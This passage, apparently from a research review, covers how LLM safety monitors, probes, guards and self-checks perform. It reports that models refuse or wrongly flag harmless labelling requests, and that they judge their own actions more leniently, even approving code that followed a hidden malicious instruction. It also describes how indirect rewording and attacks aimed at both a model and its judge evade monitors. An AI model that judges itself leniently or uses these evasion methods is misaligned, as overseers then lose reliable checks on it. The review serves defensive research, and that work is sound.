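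Computing the same score at the position just before the reply gave the best result in the table. But the score there mostly reflects the model's tendency to refuse, so it isn't an independent check. It does better than the recorded refusals partly because it also detects near-refusals and refusals without a standard phrase, which the researchers' phrase search counted as answers.

The model has a separate harm signal, but a simple average of activations doesn't extract it reliably. A probe at the end of the request, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, did better and caught about 31%, roughly as many as the model refused. A classifier trained on the same examples, but using a numerical summary of the text instead of the chat model's activations, caught 33%. So on these prompts, the activations added little information about harm beyond what the text alone provided.

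### Different signals for different kinds of harm

Latent Guard may need examples from the right domain partly because harm is not a single signal. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between topics than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other topics, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions.

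When the researchers steered requests about hate, harassment and violence away from harm, using the direction for that topic changed all the answers to "No". Using the average direction across topics changed 52% of them, and using the one for political campaigning changed 32%. A monitor whose examples cover the wrong topics could therefore miss a large part of the signal.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, isolated what is specific to each topic. For each of 11 topics, they used 100 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request for a post that mocks an ethnic group and one for a post that celebrates it. They computed a harm direction for the topic and removed the part it shares with harm in general:

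topic-specific part = v − (v · g) g

Here v is the harm direction for the topic, g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1, and v · g measures how far v extends along g.

The researchers then added the topic-specific part to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The parts for hate and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models tested. The effect on refusals varied more between models.

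In Qwen2.5 7B, harm verdicts and refusals can diverge widely. The part specific to hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests the model classified as harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1% of requests. The part specific to illegal activity raised the share classified as harmful by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. A model moderating hate speech could therefore flag far too much content while rarely refusing.

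### Reading the probability of a refusal

A platform can also use a model's refusal signal without waiting for the model to refuse. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) does this by adding up the probabilities of words that often open a refusal:

score = Σ P(t)

The sum is over refusal words t, and P(t) is the probability that the reply begins with t. One experiment used only the word "Sorry". A prompt can score higher than others even if the model will probably answer it, because the method compares small probabilities as well as large ones.

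In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal words are unreliable on some models. Their method, LADE, uses 500 tokens whose probability of starting the reply differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers chose these tokens with Llama 3 8B and matched them to the closest tokens in other models. To classify a new prompt, LADE compares the probabilities of these tokens with those for known harmful prompts, and flags the new prompt if the five nearest are close enough on average.

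| Model | False alarms, refusal words only | Accuracy, refusal words only | Accuracy with added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39% | 76.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46% | 71.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 93.1% | 96.5% |

With refusal words alone, the method caught over 93% of harmful prompts on all three models. On Mistral and Qwen2 it also raised too many false alarms, even though the harmless prompts were ordinary exam questions, maths problems and everyday instructions. Qwen2 and Qwen3 use the same refusal tokens, so the tokens can't explain the gap between those two models. Lee and colleagues attribute it to Qwen2's less consistent way of refusing.

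The result may also come from how LADE rescales the probabilities of its chosen tokens to add up to one. If the version with only refusal words does the same, it doesn't measure how likely a refusal is overall. A prompt the model would almost never refuse could then look like a harmful one because the refusal words appear in similar proportions. Adding more tokens would partly fix this, so the result is weaker evidence against the simple sum in *Toxicity Detection for Free*.

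On Llama 3 8B, LADE classified an average of 96.9% of prompts correctly across ten test sets, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard. It took 34 milliseconds per prompt, while WildGuard took 553. But the researchers chose the threshold setting that scored best on their benchmarks, which may have inflated the result. LADE made more mistakes on harmless prompts closer to sensitive subjects. On Mistral and Qwen2, it wrongly flagged 13% to 14% of health questions, and 28% and 22%, respectively, of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

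LADE also gives some evidence that post-training can help a moderator. Its accuracy was 68% on the base model Gemma 7B and 94% on the instruction-trained version. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to safety training, but the rest of the instruction training could also explain it.

It is unclear how independent LADE is of the model's refusals. It reads the first word of the reply, where the refusal signal is strong, so it may share many of the model's blind spots. But it worked just as well when the researchers rebuilt it from only the 19 harmful example prompts that Llama 3 had not refused, so the tokens evidently carry more information than the final choice between refusing and answering.

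### Why a refusal is a poor verdict

These results make it unlikely that refusal training simply erases a model's ability to detect harm. If a chat model refuses to label a post, a probe or a fixed answer format might still recover a verdict. Treating the refusal itself as a verdict of harm works poorly. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the models refused about 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 2% of a platform's content were harmful, only about 13% of refusals would involve harmful content, and about two-thirds of the harmful content would get through.

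A refusal is also ambiguous. As Joad and colleagues' categories show, a model may decline because a request is incomplete or because the model lacks a needed ability, and neither reason indicates whether the request is harmful. Even a refusal on safety grounds may be based on the developer's rules instead of the platform's.

All of these experiments used requests to a chatbot, except Zhao and colleagues' tests on moderation collections. In a moderation prompt, the harm signal could reflect the post, the request to label it, or both. Llama 2 13B would be a good model to test because it refused so many labelling requests. If its harm score separated offensive from inoffensive posts among those it refused to label, the score would provide a usable verdict despite the refusals. If the score were high for both, the model would be confusing the post with the request before it refused.

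## Models that check their own prompts and answers

A chat model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. Self-checking is a simpler way to get the same information. The platform sends the prompt or the finished answer back to the model, or to a second copy of it, and asks whether the text is harmful. If the reply is yes, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer.

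A prompt check can stop a harmful request before the model starts to answer it. An answer check can catch harmful output even if nothing in the prompt looked suspicious. However, *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), points out that an answer check has to wait for the answer and can cause a noticeable delay.

A model might judge a text correctly even though it failed to refuse the request that produced it. It usually commits to refusing or answering in the first few words of its reply, when a jailbreak may still be disguising the harm. The harm is easier to see in a finished answer, since instructions for making explosives are recognisable whatever story the prompt used to request them. A model that has begun with "Sure, here is" also tends to keep complying, but a fresh copy asked to check the answer has no such opening to continue, because it receives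 the text only as material to classify. Using the same model as the checker also requires no extra model or training data.

A copy of a model that checks the original's prompts and answers has had the same harmlessness training. It may therefore refuse to give a verdict, or it may flag harmless text, as chat models sometimes do when they classify people's posts.

### LLM Self Defense

In an early test, *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model then judged its own answers and the other model's, without seeing the prompts that had produced them. The researchers put the question about harm either before or after the answer.

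| Judge | Author of the answers | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, text first | False alarms, question first | False alarms, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Both judges caught at least 96% of the harmful answers in every condition, so nearly all of Llama 2's errors were false alarms. When the question came before the text, it flagged an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Putting the text first removed many of these errors. Safety training may have made Llama 2 react to the word "harmful" before it reached the text, but the researchers tested no version without that training. GPT-3.5, which also had safety training, raised no false alarms.

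Phute and colleagues concluded that self-checking cuts the success rate of attacks to almost zero. But the test was easy because they hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicit. They also sorted the verdicts by hand, since Llama 2 didn't always follow the required format.

### The same check on newer models

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, tested Phute and colleagues' check on three newer models against seven kinds of jailbreak. They compared it with their own method, SAGE, which tells the model to judge whether the request is harmful and then answer or refuse in the same reply. The table shows how often a jailbreak got a reply with no standard refusal phrase.

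| Model | No check | Phute and colleagues' check | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 25% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 29% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 7% | 1% |

The older check helped all three models, but a jailbreak that disguises the request as computer code still succeeded in 86% of attempts on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

The check also seems to have blocked harmless questions. On a standard exam, Gemma's score fell from 69% to 50% and Llama's from 75% to 59%. Ding and colleagues suggest that false alarms caused the drops. The check took 12 to 27 seconds per prompt, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 7 seconds for SAGE.

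Ding and colleagues also compared how well each model recognised harmful requests as a judge and resisted them as a chatbot. On one type of jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B recognised every harmful request but resisted only 34% of them. On another, Qwen2.5 7B recognised 84% and resisted 8%. But these prompts were all harmful, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged most of the harmless items in Safety-Flag, which may partly explain its perfect score.

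Larger models have a similar gap. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Having the same model check each prompt first would have blocked those answers.

Asking a model to judge whether a request is safe may change how it processes the request. Ding and colleagues found that jailbreaks shifted a model's final-layer activations towards those for harmless requests, and that adding an instruction to judge safety shifted them back. The instruction contains words about harm, so part of the shift back could come from its wording rather than from better recognition that the request is harmful.

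### Comparisons with separate guards

Mariaccia and colleagues ran general models and specialised detectors on the same prompts. GPT-4 caught 87% of the plainly harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo, the best of five specialised systems, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%. Llama Guard 4 caught about 63% on average across 11 types of harm, compared with about 85% for GPT-4. They do not report Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate. GPT-4 had an advantage because it had helped to label the prompts.

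The researchers had to leave out Meta's general Llama models because these gave no usable verdict on more than half of the prompts. The researchers don't report how many of these failures were refusals. Whatever the cause, a platform running one of those models could not have relied on it to check its own prompts with that question.

By Waibl and colleagues' 2026 comparison, guards had caught up with general models on plainly harmful content, and a typical guard was about five times as fast as a typical general model. General models still did better on jailbreaks. The typical dedicated detector flagged 50% of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, while the typical general model flagged 14%. General models also had higher typical detection rates on three of the four jailbreak collections.

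These comparisons measure how well general models judge text from other sources. They are a good guide to self-checking only if a model judges its own output as strictly as text from elsewhere.

### Leniency towards a model's own output

Phute and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each judge their own answers and the other's. Each model caught all of the other's harmful answers but missed one or two of its own 50. Llama 2 also raised fewer false alarms on its own answers than on GPT-3.5's. Leniency toward their own answers could explain both results, but the two models had written different answers, and one or two misses could easily be chance.

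*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by keeping the text the same and changing only where it appeared. Ten models rated code changes and actions such as sending an email. In the baseline, the action was in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated an action in its previous turn or one it had just produced in the same reply.

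The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 when it appeared in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared in the model's own turn. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

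The bias also made it harder for the model to tell good work from bad. In a new conversation, the model rated a working code change higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the change was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and it often disappeared when another model had. A developer who tests a self-checker on stock examples could therefore miss this bias.

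Running the check in a new conversation, as Phute and colleagues' method does, largely avoids the bias. SAGE assesses the user's request before the model answers, so the model has no earlier answer to judge leniently. Khullar and colleagues suspect that training models to behave consistently contributes to the bias, but their experiments don't link the bias to refusal training. Most of their tests involve code and computer use, so the effect on ordinary chatbot answers could be smaller.

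Evidence on whether models favour their own family is weaker:

- *MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same simulated counselling answers. They agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's answers and 62% of Gemini 2.5's, which the researchers take as a sign that neither favours its own family. But if each judge were lenient towards its own family, agreement would fall for both, so the similar rates don't rule this out.
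- In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that GPT-5 counted as compliance. GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with human judgments. The two models may simply be poor at recognising refusals, whoever wrote them.
- *ADVERSA* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 judge both their own and each other's answers, but its 15 conversations were too few to settle the question.

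Familiarity with a text can also make a judge stricter. In an early run of Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, many of which an uncensored Mistral model had written. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the small model detected 94%, while other judges' scores barely changed. The researchers think the small model was responding to the uncensored model's style, which was associated with harmful content in this test set.

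Self-flagging rates are also a poor basis for comparing models. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models review their own claims about users for unsupported guesses. Models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to have more faults according to an outside judge (correlation −0.60, but very uncertain). Within a single model, the self-review still ranked claims moderately well. The study didn't involve harmful content, but the same problem could arise there, because a low flag rate can mean either safe answers or a lenient checker.

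### When one input misleads both

The main objection to self-checking is that the model and its judge share weights and training, so an input that misleads one may mislead the other. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, published by the security vendor HiddenLayer in October 2025, McCauley and Schulz reported that one input could get past both a model and the language-model judges in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit.

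The most important measure is how many harmful requests the model answers and the judge also lets through. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts failures at both stages for 100 harmful requests. Under attacks designed only against the answering model, Vicuna 7B answered 95% of the requests when it had no judge. Adding a second model as judge stopped nearly all of these attacks.

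They then designed attacks to mislead the model and the judge together. The table shows one such test, in which Vicuna answered and each judge saw both the prompt and the answer.

| Judge | Harmful requests Vicuna answered | Of these, passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 57 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 72 | 12 |
| Perspective | 57 | 47 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 57 | 57 |
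| Azure's moderation service | 57 | 57 |

Vicuna judged its own answers poorly here, but the two moderation services did even worse, so using a separate system isn't necessarily safer. Misleading both Vicuna and its judge was still harder than misleading Vicuna alone, since 49 harmful answers got through instead of 95.

Changing the judge's prompt is the easiest way to reduce shared failures. SAGE's results suggest that asking a model to assess a request can make it resist jailbreaks that it would otherwise answer. Two rewordings of SAGE's instructions worked about as well as the original, so the benefit seems to come from asking for a judgment rather than from particular phrases. But Ding and colleagues tested SAGE on existing jailbreaks, which were not designed to defeat it. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests of attacks on both answering and judging, Llama 2 answered 27 harmful requests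 and passed all 27 prompts when asked to judge them. Changing the prompt alone may therefore not help much against an attacker who expects it.

More direct evidence supports using a different model to do the checking. GPT-4 passed 1 of the 57 requests in the table, while Vicuna passed 49. In a similar test, Vicuna answered 43 requests, of which GPT-4 passed 10 and Vicuna passed 21. The gap doesn't come only from using different weights, because GPT-4 is a more capable model and the attacks appear to have been designed with Vicuna as the judge. The gap may shrink against attackers who can study the second model.

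Giving the judge the answer as well as the prompt also seems to help. Brown and colleagues tested Vicuna and Llama 2 as their own judges under two attacks on both stages. In all four comparisons, the judge passed a smaller share of requests when it had the answer too. For Llama 2 under one attack, the share fell from 27 of 27 to 15 of 28.

Showing the judge only the answer should reduce the overlap further, because the judge then never reads the attacker's text directly. When Brown and colleagues tested attacks aimed only at the answering model, judges that saw just the answer let almost no attacks through. An attacker can still influence the judge through the content of the answer, and Brown and colleagues designed an attack that does this. A judge that sees only the answer may also lack context, since a short reply such as "yes, that dose is enough" is harmful or harmless depending on the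 question.

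## Requests that both the model and its monitors miss

A separately trained guard can fail on the same requests as the model it protects, even though the two don't share weights. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne measured how often guards and probes miss the harmful requests that a chat model answers.

Developers usually report a monitor's recall on a whole set of harmful prompts. Karne argues that this credits the monitor with work the model would have done anyway. If the model would refuse a request, flagging it adds nothing. If the model would answer it, the monitor is the only thing left that can stop it. The figure to report is therefore:

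recall on answered requests = answered harmful requests that the monitor flags / all harmful requests that the model answers

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 10. A monitor that flags the 90 and passes the 10 has a recall of 90%, but it prevents no harmful answers because it flags only requests the model refuses anyway.

Flagging a request that the model already refuses can still add a little. Chat models pick their words partly at random, so a model may answer a request on one attempt after refusing it on another, and a platform can use the flags to find users who keep asking. But for comparing monitors, it makes sense to treat these flags as adding nothing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related practice, counting a guard's own blocks separately from the refusals of the model behind it.

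### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model write two variants of each, so that, counting the original, every request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct one states it plainly, and the blunt one states it without softening it at all.

Two language models checked that all the versions in each set asked for the same thing. Two people then checked 100 of the sets, and one agreed for 97 of them and the other for all 100. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

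The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open chat model from Google. It replied to each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording.

The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Softer wording could also have led to less harmful answers, so two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests instead of the softened ones. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who read a sample of 200 answers judged nearly all of them harmful.

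The number of requests that both the model and its monitor appear to miss depends heavily on how a researcher defines "answered". Mishra and colleagues searched for refusal phrases to decide which harmful prompts had been answered. In an audit of 135 replies counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in unusual words. A monitor that passes requests that get such replies does much less damage than its recall suggests, so it is important that Karne used judges to read the replies.

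### What seven monitors caught

Karne tested seven monitors: four guards, two probes that read Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares those activations with averages for harmful and harmless examples. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept it the same for all three wordings.

The first two columns of figures below cover the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a wording that Gemma answered.

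| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The three monitors that read Gemma's activations caught more of the refused requests than any guard did, but fewer of the answered ones than three of the four guards did. They would look like the best choice in a test that used only refused requests.

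Recall on answered requests is a better guide than the gap between the two columns. The gap is smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it still missed 45% of the answered requests. Its gap was also much wider on the direct versions, where it caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. Its scores are so close to the maximum that numerical noise changed 17% to 25% of its verdicts between runs. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

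The model and its monitor failed on many of the same versions. Of the 1,941 versions, Gemma answered 423 and Qwen3Guard missed about 466. If these failures were unrelated, about 102 versions would have got past both. By Karne's figures, about 277 did. The exact excess depends on the test having equal numbers of each wording, which real traffic would not have.

Gemma might answer milder requests, which guards have less reason to flag, and this could explain part of the gap among requests worded the same way. It doesn't explain why the same request gets past both Gemma and the guards when the wording changes. The gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four guards. With Qwen3-32B as the protected model, the best guard passed 195 of the 470 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

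### Why a high AUROC can hide the misses

AUROC, a common metric for monitors, is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On the indirect versions, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but flagged only 22% of the requests that Gemma answered.

The two figures are compatible because a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate flags a prompt only if it scores above 99% of harmless prompts. If every harmful request scored above exactly 95% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.95, but the monitor would catch none of the harmful requests at this threshold. AUROC also averages over all harmful requests, so high scores on requests the model refuses can offset low scores on requests it answers.

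A platform can lower the threshold for flagging a request, but the benefit varies by monitor. When Karne allowed a 10% false alarm rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Every monitor continued to catch refused requests more often than answered ones.

The number of requests a monitor misses also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set its threshold. When Karne set the thresholds on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, Qwen3Guard let through 330 of the 344 requests instead of 245. The harmless prompts in that collection tend to get higher scores, so keeping false alarms at 1% requires a higher threshold.

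*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes. They often separate broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well, but legitimate requests can cover the same topics as harmful ones. On 70 same-topic pairs, the probes' scores overlapped so much that catching more harmful requests meant blocking more legitimate ones. A platform that needs to permit medical or security research would learn little from an AUROC measured on easier requests.

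### Stacking monitors

Using several monitors should help if each catches what the others miss. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

But two monitors also raise more false alarms than one, and this pair flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have let 116 requests through. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total, the best pair let 163 through, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together let 184 through. Averaging two monitors' scores did better than the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which let 133 through.

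Karne attributes the failure of stacking to the monitors missing the same kind of request. Fifteen of the pairs did miss more of the 344 requests together than expected if their failures were independent, but the excess was small, at most 23 requests. The best pair missed 163, compared with an expected 149. Once a request is worded so that Gemma answers it, the monitors' misses are close to independent. Stacking fails mostly because every monitor is weak on these requests and because the monitors share a false alarm budget, so each one has to use a stricter threshold.

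Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also found that much of the overlap comes from the requests. They put seven safeguards around the chat model Vicuna 7B and used automated attacks to elicit 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. The correlation between two safeguards' failures averaged 0.59, excluding pairs that included the guard. Two runs of the same attack without any safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so the 0.59 need not reflect a flaw the safeguards share. When the researchers adjusted for how easily Vicuna produced each behaviour unprotected, the average fell to 0.17.

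The attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard alone and 2% of the time against all seven safeguards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But using all seven raised the share of harmless prompts that got no answer from 26% to 83%. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

Combining monitors can still help if they use different information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and adding the probe helped more than adding a second classifier. The researchers chose each combination's weights using the test set, so the gain may be somewhat smaller in practice.

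### How explicit wording affects the harm signal

To see why softer wording gets past both the model and its monitors, Karne measured the harm signal in Gemma's activations at the end of the request, as Zhao and colleagues did. Scores are in standard deviations (SD) above the average for harmless prompts, with the SD also calculated from harmless prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 SD, depending on the wording, and those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 SD. On average, the 344 requests scored 3.8 SD lower in the softest version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version.

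Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1 SD, between the averages for answered and refused requests, so a monitor built on this signal misses the same requests as the model. The harm signal in Qwen3Guard's own activations behaved similarly and fell by 2.1 SD for the same 344 requests.

These are correlations, so Karne also tested whether explicitness changes a guard's verdict. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one, which gives an explicitness direction. For the other half, Karne left the indirect text unchanged and added this direction while the guard processed it:

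steered activation = original activation + α × d × e

Here e is the direction scaled to length 1, d is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions, and α sets the strength. With α at 1, the activations move as far as rewriting the request bluntly would move them on average. The table gives the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged.

| α | Explicitness direction | Same, harm signal removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
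|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The most informative column is the one for harmless requests. Karne computed its direction from indirect and blunt versions of ordinary prompts, so it contains bluntness without harmful content, yet it still made the guard flag nearly everything. Much of the effect also remained after Karne removed the harm signal from the original direction, although directions that Karne did not remove may also represent harm.

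Karne concludes that both the model and the monitors treat explicitness as a sign of harm. The experiment supports this for Qwen3Guard, the only guard Karne steered. But Karne steered only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether bluntness alone would make the guard flag harmless ones. Strong words alone probably wouldn't, since Qwen3Guard flagged only 0.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain words such as "kill". Bluntness may instead strengthen the guard's response to harm it has already partly detected.

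Some sensitivity to wording is also reasonable. The people who confirmed that the three versions asked for the same thing compared them side by side, whereas a guard is given only one. A blunt version may state a malicious aim that an indirect one only implies, and real users who write indirectly may more often be innocent. A platform may therefore not be able to avoid all of the drop in recall without flagging innocent users.

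### Training a guard on every wording

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. The fine-tuned versions differed in their training data. Karne reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then measured false alarms on indirectly worded harmless prompts and on XSTest. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

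| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | False alarms, indirect harmless | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, all wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a limit on changes | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

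Training the guard on all wordings of the harmful requests raised its recall from 24% to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. All the indirect text in its training data had been labelled unsafe, so it learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings removed most of these false alarms and left recall at 89%.

Harmless prompts that contain harmful-sounding words still caused false alarms. Fine-tuning on harmful requests in their original wording had raised false alarms on XSTest even more, so the variety of wordings was not the cause. The ordinary harmless prompts contained few such words, and the guard evidently learned to associate the words themselves with harm. For the last version in the table, Karne added harmless requests that contain these words and penalised changes from the original guard's scores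 on harmless text. This halved the false alarms on XSTest, but recall on persuasively worded requests fell from 36% to 23%.

A more common remedy for over-flagging is to train on hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench to the guard's training data. When the rest of that data had harmful requests only in their original wording, recall on indirect requests that the model had answered fell to 4%, and the guard caught none of the persuasively worded requests. When the data had every wording of both harmful and harmless requests, recall on the answered indirect requests stayed at 91%, but recall on the 24 other sets fell from 55% to 44%, its level before fine-tuning.

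According to Karne, OR-Bench's safe prompts tend to approach sensitive subjects indirectly, and so do persuasive harmful requests. A guard that sees this style only with the label "safe" learns to classify it as safe. The same reasoning explains the other results in the table. The training data needs both safe and harmful examples of each style, or the guard will judge requests by their style.

The 89% is probably higher than a platform would get on its own traffic, because the same language model, with the same instructions, wrote the indirect versions for both training and testing. The rise from 44% to 55% on the other sets is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material. All the requests were also single messages in English. Even so, lowering the original guard's threshold would not have achieved as much. When Karne allowed it a 10% false alarm rate, it caught only 68% of the answered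 indirect requests.

The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. With every wording of both harmful and harmless requests, its recall on answered indirect requests rose from 5% to about 90%, but it flagged 30% of XSTest's safe prompts. The version with extra harmless examples and a limit on changes reduced that false positive rate to 13%.

Guards that judge answers can also rely on phrases typical of refusals as a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that, in five guards that label refusals, such phrases changed the refusal label 25% of the time. Suppressing the internal components involved reduced this rate to 8%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

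### Shared errors without shared weights

If two systems miss the same requests, one may have inherited the weakness from the other, or both may have acquired it separately. None of Karne's four guards derives from Gemma, so shared weights can't explain why they miss requests that Gemma answers. Refusal training is harder to rule out, because some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are built from chat models that have had it.

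A simpler classifier provides better evidence. Mishra and colleagues trained one on word frequencies in 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, without a neural network or refusal training. They then paired harmful prompts that a chat model had refused with harmful prompts that it had answered. The classifier gave the refused prompt the higher score in 62% of pairs, compared with 71% for Latent Guard and 50% expected by chance. Part of the overlap between what the model and its monitor miss must therefore come from the words in the prompts.

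Training data could plausibly explain why the model and its monitor miss the same requests. Many datasets of harmful prompts state the harm openly, so any system trained on them can learn to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne's experiments show that changing the mix of wordings in the training data can remove much of this weakness or make it worse. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents another separately trained guard and reports that it misses some harmful requests that are phrased indirectly, without explicit harm words.

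The overlap can be large for persuasive requests. Mishra and colleagues tested 750 harmful requests that each argued why the model should help. Llama 3 8B answered 366 requests that both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard also missed, compared with 411 for Gemma 3 12B and 568 for Qwen3 8B. These counts include partial and sanitised answers, because the researchers again used refusal phrases to identify refusals.

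Some monitors inherit the model's failures, as Latent Guard does when it reads the refusal signal just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues accept Karne's explanation for scores at the end of the request, but attribute the overlap in missed requests just before the reply to the monitor copying the model's decision. Two monitors can therefore, for different reasons, have similar recall on requests the model answered, and training on more wordings addresses only one of those reasons.

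Language models that judge the quality of answers also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. They estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

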